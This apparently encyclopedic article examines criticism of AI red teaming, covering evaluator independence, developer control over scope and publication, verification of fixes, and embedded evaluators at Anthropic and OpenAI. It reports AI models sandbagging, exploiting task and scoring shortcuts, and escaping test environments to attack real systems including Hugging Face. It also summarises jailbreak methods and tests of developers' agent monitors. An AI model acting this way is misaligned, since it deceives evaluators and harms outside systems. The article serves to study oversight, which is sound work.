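# Criticism of AI red teaming: independence, transparency and verified fixes

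## How an AI red-team exercise runs and who controls each step

In AI red teaming, a group called a red team attacks or provokes an AI system to find its faults before others do. The target may be a model alone, such as the language model behind a chatbot, or a whole product with its filters, tools and account rules. A 2023 US executive order defined the practice as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and added that testers often work with the developer, the company that builds the model. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that this wording does not specify who should take part, with what resources, or what should happen to the results.

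The term "red team" comes from military planning. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with a red team in the Soviet role. The National Security Agency brought the method into computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to attack classified systems as an intruder would. AI companies adopted the method much later. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and in 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

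Red teaming differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring. Anyone can run a benchmark on several models and compare the results, whereas a red teamer adapts each attack to the model's last answer. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that benchmarks make comparison possible, but that many serious risks come to light only through adaptive testing and the study of failures in real use. Red teaming also differs from an audit, which checks a company's practices and claims against a standard. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

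Recent documents don't use these words consistently, partly because one organisation often does several of the jobs under a single agreement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) uses "evaluation" to cover red teaming, tests of safeguards and assessments of whether a model behaves as intended. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, uses "assessment" in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) to cover document reviews, re-runs of a developer's own tests and adversarial testing (another name for red teaming). The companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An evaluator, in this usage, is an outside organisation that tests a model or reviews a developer's safety claims. METR, a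 nonprofit that does both, explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything.

### Who the testers are

Much of the argument about red teaming concerns the testers' relation to the developer. In the 2025 talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, sorted testing into three kinds by that relation.

In first-party testing, the developer's own staff test the model. DeepMind's red teaming of its language model Gopher, one of six cases that Feffer and colleagues examined, is an example. DeepMind used language models as the attackers, an approach that usually requires full access to the target's parameters.

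In second-party testing, the developer selects or contracts outsiders. Longpre put the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and OpenAI's network of outside red teamers in this group. In a recent case, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, assessed OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to NPR, the two had agreed on five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received four. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation will often need at least 20.

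The developer neither selects nor controls third-party testers, who may be users, journalists, academics or hackers. One example of third-party testing is the set of attacks that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Longpre and colleagues cite these attacks as evidence that many AI systems share flaws, so whoever finds one must notify each affected company separately. Longpre considers third-party testing the most independent of the three kinds, but he wants all three because in-house teams have deeper access and more expertise in the product. Outsiders who test without an invitation run a legal risk unless the company offers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith under stated rules.

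Developers arrange most of what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls third-party assessment, so Longpre's division would class it as second-party testing. Readers can easily miss this difference in a company announcement, where "third-party" may mean only that the testers work for another employer.

### Scope, testers and access

A red-team exercise that a developer commissions has eight steps: scope, choice of testers, access to the model, attacks, findings, mitigation, repeat test and publication. The developer controls most of them. Critics focus on the choice of testers, the repeat test and publication.

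*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest developer's account of the early steps. Internal teams generally set the first priorities, because they have seen the early test results and know which new abilities to expect. They work from a threat model, a statement of who might do what harm to whom. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Outside testers can then add to the priorities or make them more specific.

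Feffer and colleagues want the organisers to write down more at this stage, including the exact version under test, the level of risk they will accept and what counts as success. In computer security, a document called the rules of engagement customarily sets out in advance what a red team may attack and how. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want AI red teams to adopt this practice so that each side can hold the other to account.

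The developer also picks the testers, who may be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms, and this choice affects what the exercise finds. In the cases Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers with little time kept to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, while subject experts chose other risks and explored them in more detail.

The first criticism concerns who chooses the evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026) reports experts' concern that evaluators chosen by Anthropic and OpenAI may not be independent. The developers accept that independence matters. Ahmad and colleagues list reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest" among the benefits of bringing in outsiders, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators should hold no equity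 in the company they evaluate. Such a rule removes one financial tie, but developers still choose their evaluators.

The developer also decides which version of the system testers can access and how they access it. A version without safeguards shows what the underlying model can do, but its faults may be gone by release. Testing the released product shows most accurately how the safeguards perform, but by then users already have it. Ahmad and colleagues describe two stages in between, one with some of the safeguards in place and one with nearly all of them. Testers can send attacks automatically through a programming interface, while the ordinary consumer product shows them what a user would encounter.

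The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to give assessors only the information the assessment needs, and to protect training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It also expects assessors to keep confidentiality agreements, usually non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid testers to reveal specified information without the developer's consent. Developers also limit testers' time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

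### Attacks and findings

Testers have the most freedom during the attacks. They may write prompts by hand, have another model generate them, or collect a few good ones by hand and have a model produce more like them. The Frontier Model Forum lists typical techniques, such as crafting a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, or wearing down the model's refusals over a long conversation. Testers may also look for cases in which two of the developer's policies conflict, or try an alternative notation for a chemical compound that the filters detect only by its common name. OpenAI lets testers follow their own ideas in exploratory campaigns, but in more structured ones it specifies the subject areas, the threat models and the format for reporting results.

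Suppose a red team writes 20 prompts, each meant to draw a forbidden answer from a chatbot, and tries each one 10 times. Repetition is necessary because a language model's output varies between runs, so a prompt may fail several times and then work. In 200 attempts, the team obtains 10 forbidden answers, spread over 8 of the 20 prompts. Testers commonly express this result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or sometimes of prompts, that produced the forbidden behaviour. The raw audit data behind the rate are the prompts, the full outputs, the logs, the scores and the settings the team used.

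OpenAI asks its red teamers to record each prompt with the model's output, the category of the problem, a risk level and notes on how they chose that level. The developer then decides what counts as a fault. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a central difficulty after a campaign, because staff must work out whether an existing policy covers an example and whether the example breaks it. If no policy applies, staff must write one or change the behaviour they want from the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. In the invented case, a developer might accept all 10 answers as violations or decide that some were harmless, which would lower the attack success rate without any change to the model.

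### Mitigation and the repeat test

The developer chooses and carries out mitigations, which are changes to the model or the system around it that are meant to remove or reduce a fault. When red teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the voice of the person speaking to it, OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and a test that detects departures from the preset voice. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts based on the red teamers' prompts, and used a classifier to check that the language model in front of the image generator refused or rewrote the bad requests.

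Repairs of this kind are less certain than repairs to ordinary software, where a small change to the code can often close a security hole. Sinha and colleagues stress that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, and they advise defenders to make attacks harder by putting several layers of protection around the model. Researchers have worked for over a decade on images altered to fool a classifier, with little progress. The Frontier Model Forum itself reports that safety training often changes a model only shallowly, and that a safeguard that stops a direct request may fail against an indirect one.

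After a fix, someone needs to try the old attacks and close variants of them on the changed system. A fix is verified when this test, run on the version in use, shows that the fault and its close variants are gone. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a company decides on release. Majumdar and colleagues think that a red-team exercise without such follow-up is merely performative. They ask an organisation to track the findings, rank them by importance, and verify that its fixes work and cause no new problems, but not to deal with every risk its red team finds.

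A second criticism is that the developer normally decides whether a repeat test takes place, who runs it and on which version. In one of OpenAI's own examples, red teamers got sexually explicit pictures past the defences of its DALL-E systems by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI then reinforced the mitigations before it deployed the system, but they do not mention a second attempt by the people who had found the weakness. OpenAI may well have made one internally, and its practice of turning red teamers' prompts into automated tests would make that easy, but readers cannot tell from the account. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that results apply only to the moment of testing, since models change after release, and they conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set from outside and accountability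 for the risks it uncovers.

### Publication

The public usually learns the results from the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer writes the card and decides what to include. Ahmad and colleagues list items that a company "might choose" to disclose: the versions tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, only three led to the release of specific examples of harmful behaviour. In one of those three, Anthropic published a full set of 38,961 attacks. Developers have reasons to withhold some information. A working jailbreak helps criminals as well as researchers, and Anthropic says that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

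The third criticism concerns developers' control over what evaluators publish. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now", although some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. Whether they can do so depends on their agreement with the developer. Reuters describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, but the company can require them to remove passages. They may challenge these redactions in public. The third tier is for embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer's offices and systems and have similar publication rights. In October 2026 METR was in the third tier and SecureBio in the first.

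## The case for independent red teams and outside oversight of repairs

At a workshop in October 2024 Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described the usual practice in AI as one in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". According to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), she thought this could bias evaluations and make their results hard to apply outside the setting of the test. Many critics of AI red teaming share her complaint. In its strongest form, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

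1. A developer gains from a clean result.
2. The developer controls the scope of the test, the testers' access and what the public learns.
3. People outside the company therefore cannot tell a thorough test from a token one.
4. So someone without the developer's interest should run the test, and should also check what the developer changed afterwards.

The first premise is factual, though the developer's interest is mixed. A clean result helps a company release on schedule and reassure customers and regulators. But a fault that surfaces after release usually does the company more harm than one found in private, so it also has a reason to look hard. The premise is therefore easier to defend as a claim about published results than about how hard companies search for faults. The argument also doesn't require anyone to cheat, because a short deadline or a narrow scope chosen for ordinary business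 reasons leaves readers just as ignorant.

The second premise is also factual and a matter of degree. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators.

The third premise does not follow from the first two alone. It holds only where the developer or the tester publishes too little for a reader to judge the work. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, recommends disclosure because it lets readers assess an evaluation's quality and limits, and lets other evaluators repeat it where feasible. For example, SecureBio disclosed how little time it had with OpenAI's Astra model, so readers can see that its test was short.

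The conclusion is a judgement that depends on how one weighs public knowledge against cost, delay and confidentiality, and on whether there are skilled testers with no stake in the result. Few people in the industry reject outside testing altogether. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence agreed at least somewhat that such companies should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessments can add independence of method "in appropriate contexts". But critics object to companies choosing the red teams they commission.

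The argument also applies to repairs. In the invented exercise from the previous section, 8 of 20 prompts drew a forbidden answer. Suppose the developer then reports that none of the eight still works. That report would be true if the developer had removed the underlying fault, but also if it had only added a filter that recognises those eight wordings. An outsider who sees only the report cannot tell which change the developer made.

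### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gathered much of the early evidence for these premises in 2024. They compared six red-team exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. Microsoft ran one of the exercises on Bing Chat, OpenAI one on GPT-4, DeepMind one on Gopher and Anthropic two on versions of Claude. The sixth was the public event at DEF CON in 2023. The researchers found these cases through company reports and news stories, and they warn that the cases do not represent everything the industry does.

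The exercises differed on most of the points needed to compare them. Some organisers held a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. A few had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, but most looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. In two cases, red teaming lasted six or seven months before release, whereas crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. No organiser published the full cost.

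The research papers varied just as much. In 42 of them, people used AI models to write attacks or spot bad answers, and in 20 others, people did this work by hand. Fourteen described programs that altered a prompt until the model's defences failed. The remaining 28 focused on attacking one aspect of a system, such as its weaker handling of less common languages. Because researchers called all of this red teaming, readers learn little about the testing from a company's statement that it has red-teamed a model.

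All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The review may have missed cases where one did, since a company that shelved a model privately would probably have published no report. The developers proposed or made mitigations, but they often withheld the details and had no standard way of reporting an improvement, so Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether anyone had dealt adequately with a risk.

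Academic researchers who reported weaknesses to developers had little more success, and most of the weaknesses persisted. One exception was an attack by a group led by Milad Nasr that made ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. OpenAI changed the product to make the attack less likely to succeed, but only after the group published its paper, which it did 90 days after first notifying the company.

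These gaps led Feffer and colleagues to their best-known warning, that red teaming without clear reporting and follow-up could be reduced to an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as an assurance without saying what it found or fixed. They also said that some uses of red teaming verge on "security theater", measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. They objected to the public use of red teaming as an answer to every worry about a model's safety, but accepted that companies may use it effectively in private. Writers who repeat the phrase often miss this limit to the criticism.

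Their study also complicates the critics' conclusion. A company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, because it has a conflict of interest. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it, but they often have no power to enforce it. An independent red team would therefore tell people more about a model without necessarily changing what the developer does. Feffer and colleagues suggest mixed teams, along with some way to make a company disclose what the team recommended and what the company did in response. Their questions for future exercises include who is in charge of each mitigation, how to test whether it works, and who will be accountable.

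### What has changed since 2024

Much of this was still true in 2026. Evaluators told NPR in September that the field has no standards for their dealings with developers or for what their reports should contain. Anthropic acknowledged that month that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed existing resources for evaluating AI and found that few covered both how people build and deploy a system and what the system then does. Few came with evidence that they were usable or effective in practice. Hoda Heidari worked on both this paper and the 2024 study.

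Limited access can leave testers unsure of their results. When METR published a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, it said it had "limited access to information about the model that is important for interpreting the results". It added that its set-up could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, quotes these remarks as evidence that evaluators need to see more than a model's answers. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify developers' claims that they can keep their models under control. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from such access, but METR's remarks about o3 are consistent with its warning.

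Other developments have weakened the second and third premises, at least for a few evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, issued the AEF-1 standard in December 2025, according to *Governance*, a page by Transluce, the nonprofit that founded the network. SecureBio, METR and Transluce have begun to use it. An October 2025 post on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, listed in METR's *Updates*, gives METR's recommendations on the company's risk experiments and describes OpenAI's follow-up. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues found that such public records of advice and response were largely missing. However, the post covers the design of experiments, not the repair of a fault.

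### The evaluators' conditions

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for embedded evaluators, and the evaluators responded with terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter dated 18 September, had more than 100 signatories at publication and later more than 200. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Chowdhury, Heidari and Kokotajlo, all in a personal capacity. The signatories want every leading developer to embed evaluators on at least these conditions:

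1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and they disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No leading developer owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and they accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise. It lets them tell others where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
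3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak to the board promptly and without a filter. Redaction has a time limit, and serves only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions or reasonable methods. Evaluators have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on even after a bad report.
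5. Evaluators see the same systems, data, tools and premises as senior employees who do comparable risk work, and can talk to staff one to one. Customers' and other third parties' sensitive data are an exception.

These conditions closely address the first three premises, but the letter covers repairs in much less detail. The signatories want evaluators to examine a developer's safeguards and any serious incidents, and an evaluator with a senior employee's access could certainly check a fix. But none of the five conditions requires a repeat test after a mitigation or specifies who should run it.

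A technical specification from the European standards body ETSI comes closer to that part of the critics' conclusion. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) explains that the specification has organisations assess an AI system repeatedly, on fixed dates or after events such as a model update. The next assessment after a fix measures its effect. The developer may assess itself or let external auditors see the reports and evidence. Because the measurements and thresholds are set in advance, the method probably suits known faults better than attacks nobody has thought of yet.

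Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, announced on the day the letter appeared, shows how the first condition might apply. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly, although it wants pooled or government money to fund the work in the long term. The letter forbids only payment that depends on the findings, so it could allow direct payment. A bigger obstacle is that, according to NPR, Accenture already has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. If that business is significant, the agreement does not meet the evaluators' minimum.

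Some critics consider the evaluators' own rules too weak. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that small assessors have a conflict of interest if they depend directly on money from the companies they assess, whether or not the fee varies with the result. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister works for the developer and offers him a much better paid job there while he is testing its model. The evaluator also worries that he won't be invited back if his report is harsh. Bak-Coleman doubts that a standard of this kind can deal with this last worry at all.

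His objection extends the critics' first premise to evaluators. If a developer's interest in a clean result is a reason for doubt, so is an evaluator's interest in being asked back. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because evaluators need expertise, and people who have it have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

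Kokotajlo wants to change the balance of power with laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR found no such law in September 2026. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. The EU's AI Office has begun to work out who would qualify, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop on the subject.

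### Critics who find red teaming too narrow

The signatories of the letter mostly want better conditions for testing, but researchers at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, doubt that red teaming can do all that companies and governments rely on it to do, whoever does the testing.

In October 2023 Friedler, Singh and colleagues reported on the DEF CON event, which some of the institute's researchers had attended, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. More than 2,200 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute slots. The organisers had set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or claim to be a licensed therapist. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful. The credit card challenge drew more than 2,000 submissions, of which more than 1,000 worked.

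The challenges were clear enough for judges to score, and Friedler and colleagues think red teaming works best under those conditions. For the same reason, the event could not reveal kinds of failure that the organisers had not thought of. Some participants doubted that the event was red teaming.

Friedler and colleagues concluded that red teaming works well for well-defined technical faults but poorly for contested harms. A tester can show that a model revealed a card number, but whether its answers are "fair" depends on a disputed definition that a red team has no authority to settle. A survey by Feffer and colleagues suggests that this difficulty affects much of the field. Of the 104 papers surveyed, 69 studied risks that people may define or weigh differently, such as hate speech, while only 19 dealt solely with risks that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaks of private information.

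Like advocates of independent testing, the Data & Society brief recommends that outsiders have transparent access to the system and that staff and money for repairs be in place before an exercise begins. But Friedler and colleagues argue that even a good red team cannot issue a seal of approval, because its findings cover only the tests it ran. They want red teaming to be used alongside outside audits, public consultation and assessments of a system's likely effects on people.

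In 2025 the institute published a longer study, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, written with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues used 26 semi-structured interviews and a literature review to study how practitioners explain why, when and how they test, what they test and who takes part. They also observed three public red-teaming events as participants. These methods give a good account of practitioners' reasoning, but they cannot show how often red teams miss serious faults or whether independent teams miss fewer.

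Singh and colleagues found that testers mostly provoke a model by prompting it. In military and security work, where red teaming is older, a red team may question an organisation's routines and assumptions as well as its equipment. Singh and colleagues connect this broader approach with research on how routine practices contributed to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Testers who only prompt a chatbot can find that it gives dangerous advice, but they cannot find out whether a manager ignored a warning about it.

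The terms in the evaluators' letter would partly allow this wider inquiry, because embedded evaluators could examine training and deployment practices and question employees in private. But the terms would not address another complaint from Singh and colleagues, that companies invite the public to test systems only after building them, so people who may be harmed have no say in what companies build.

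Others reject outside evaluation altogether. The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, whose writer wants to prevent human extinction by superintelligent AI, argues that such evaluation, including the work of METR and Apollo Research, has ended up helping AI companies. On that view, more independent evaluators would not help much.

### Why a flawed test can still be useful

Defenders of present practice can reply that a flawed test still finds faults. Some of the best evidence comes from Feffer and colleagues' six cases. In each, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The DEF CON contest was narrow, but it gave eight developers a large collection of working attacks.

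More recent exercises also support the reply, since they show that testers who work by arrangement with a developer can still find flaws that embarrass it. According to METR's list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, later spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities.

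This is a good answer to the charge that the tests are empty, but Feffer and colleagues never made that charge, and it is a weaker answer to the third premise. A demonstrable fault is real no matter who chose the tester, and a reader who can reproduce it doesn't have to trust anyone. But a report that testers found nothing, or that a fix worked, is only as reliable as the search behind it. The case for an independent tester is therefore weakest when a developer publishes faults with evidence, and strongest when the developer says that a model has no faults of a certain kind or that earlier faults have been fixed.

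## The case for testing under the developer's control

Developers welcome some outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents it as a protection against "self-confirmation". But OpenAI and Anthropic want to decide which outsiders get access and what they see, for reasons of security, technical knowledge and responsibility. Since September 2026 they have offered embedded evaluation as a way to show outsiders much more while still making those decisions themselves.

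### Unreleased models and dangerous findings

An unreleased model may lack the safeguards that the public version will have. Before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI let outside cybersecurity and biology organisations test versions with and without those safeguards. It also let a panel of biology experts use a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. A leaked copy of such a model would be more dangerous than the product. By default, OpenAI therefore gives testers models intended for release, and it provides more sensitive ones under strict security when a test requires them.

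Accidents in 2026 lend this concern some support. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from test environments that other firms had built. OpenAI disclosed a similar accident in a test that the security firm Irregular ran. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. The target's invented name matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular traced the accidents its customers had disclosed to one faulty scenario, which it fixed.

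Each additional organisation that runs a powerful model adds a place where the test set-up can fail, but a developer's own set-up can fail too. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test through an unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such accidents show the need for strict security wherever a test takes place, but do little to support keeping tests in-house.

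Developers also hold back findings that attackers could reuse. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example in which experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern that got the model past its safeguards on many different requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a program that applied the pattern at every turn of a conversation. A criminal with the pattern and the program could repeat the attack without the experts' skill.

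The case for withholding those two things is strong, at least until the developer has fixed the flaw. There is much less reason to withhold the fact that the attack worked, which OpenAI itself published, or whether the developer fixed the flaw.

Keeping commercial secrets mainly protects the company, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks it can also benefit the public. In November 2026 he defended Anthropic's decision not to reveal exactly what was speeding up its research, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He said the information was commercially sensitive and could also give others a road map for going faster.

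### Knowledge that outsiders lack

Developers argue on technical grounds that an outsider who doesn't know a model well can easily measure it wrongly. Recent models work through long tasks using a harness, software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when the harness preserved the relevant information as the task grew longer. An evaluator whose harness lacks this feature might report that the model cannot do something it can.

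A small budget can have the same effect. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the amount of text a model could process in a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides text), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on drawing out a model's best performance and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex.

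Evaluators can also overestimate a model. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Other tests need equipment that few organisations have. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain them to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. The company did the expensive retraining itself and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the process in response to their advice and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

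Ahmad and colleagues add that an internal red team may be useful where legal limits or intellectual property make outside testing impractical.

These examples are good evidence that evaluators need a developer's help, but weaker evidence that the developer should choose the questions. The UK institute's experts built their own attack program, and METR reported its own corrected estimate. The evaluators who signed the September letter asked for the same inside knowledge, along with editorial control. The gpt-oss review is the developers' best example, because outsiders probably could not have repeated the work. Even there, the developer could have let the assessors decide which experiments it should run.

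### Responsibility for the result

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability, and that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". Only the developer can retrain a model, add a safeguard or delay a release. If an outside body chose the tests and cleared the model, the developer could blame that body for any harm the model later caused. Feffer and colleagues had similar worries about approval-stamping but drew a different lesson.

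Courts may also hold the developer responsible. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that may be held responsible for such incidents can reasonably claim the right to run its own tests and decide on repairs.

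That claim does not justify the developer's control over tests run by others. A restaurant owner is responsible for the kitchen's hygiene but does not choose the inspector or decide which cupboards the inspector may open.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic compares evaluators working inside an AI company to bank examiners. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports the company's reasoning that a large bank knows its risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners inside the bank. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank cannot send them away, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators.

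Under older arrangements, a developer had to either send sensitive material outside the company or withhold it from testers. Embedding is meant to avoid this choice by having evaluators work with the material inside the company. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

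On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. According to Reuters, the six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

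The six cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models' neural networks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that the company will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the question is important enough. The METR team also works separately from METR's other researchers, so even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects cannot see the team's work.

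Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR's gives something like an employee's view. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Anthropic described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage, and it was still talking to Hugging Face about a possible role.

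### Four evaluators at OpenAI

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors, each with a particular subject. OpenAI said it would base access on what each evaluation needed, and that access could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

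METR is to look for misaligned behaviour, which the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. This kind of training has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earns a high score. METR can sample checkpoints (versions of the model saved during the run), records of what the model did, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. It sets its own priorities within that one run and within limits agreed with OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes text from OpenAI that also describes a preliminary agreement for METR to test the monitoring system again.

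Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of its attempts to correct behaviour during training, and researchers who can explain them. It also promised the tools and computing power for Apollo to run its own tests.

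Transluce has a shorter and narrower assignment. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, to judge how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and the exploitation of scoring rules. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the staff will have access to a few models, including at least one internal model, as well as the models' unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

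Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker case of independent assessment than the other three.

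It is too early to judge these pilots by their results. Transluce's work was due to begin in December, and Apollo's four-month pilot runs into 2027. METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, but McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised.

### Why Apollo wants to test before the final version

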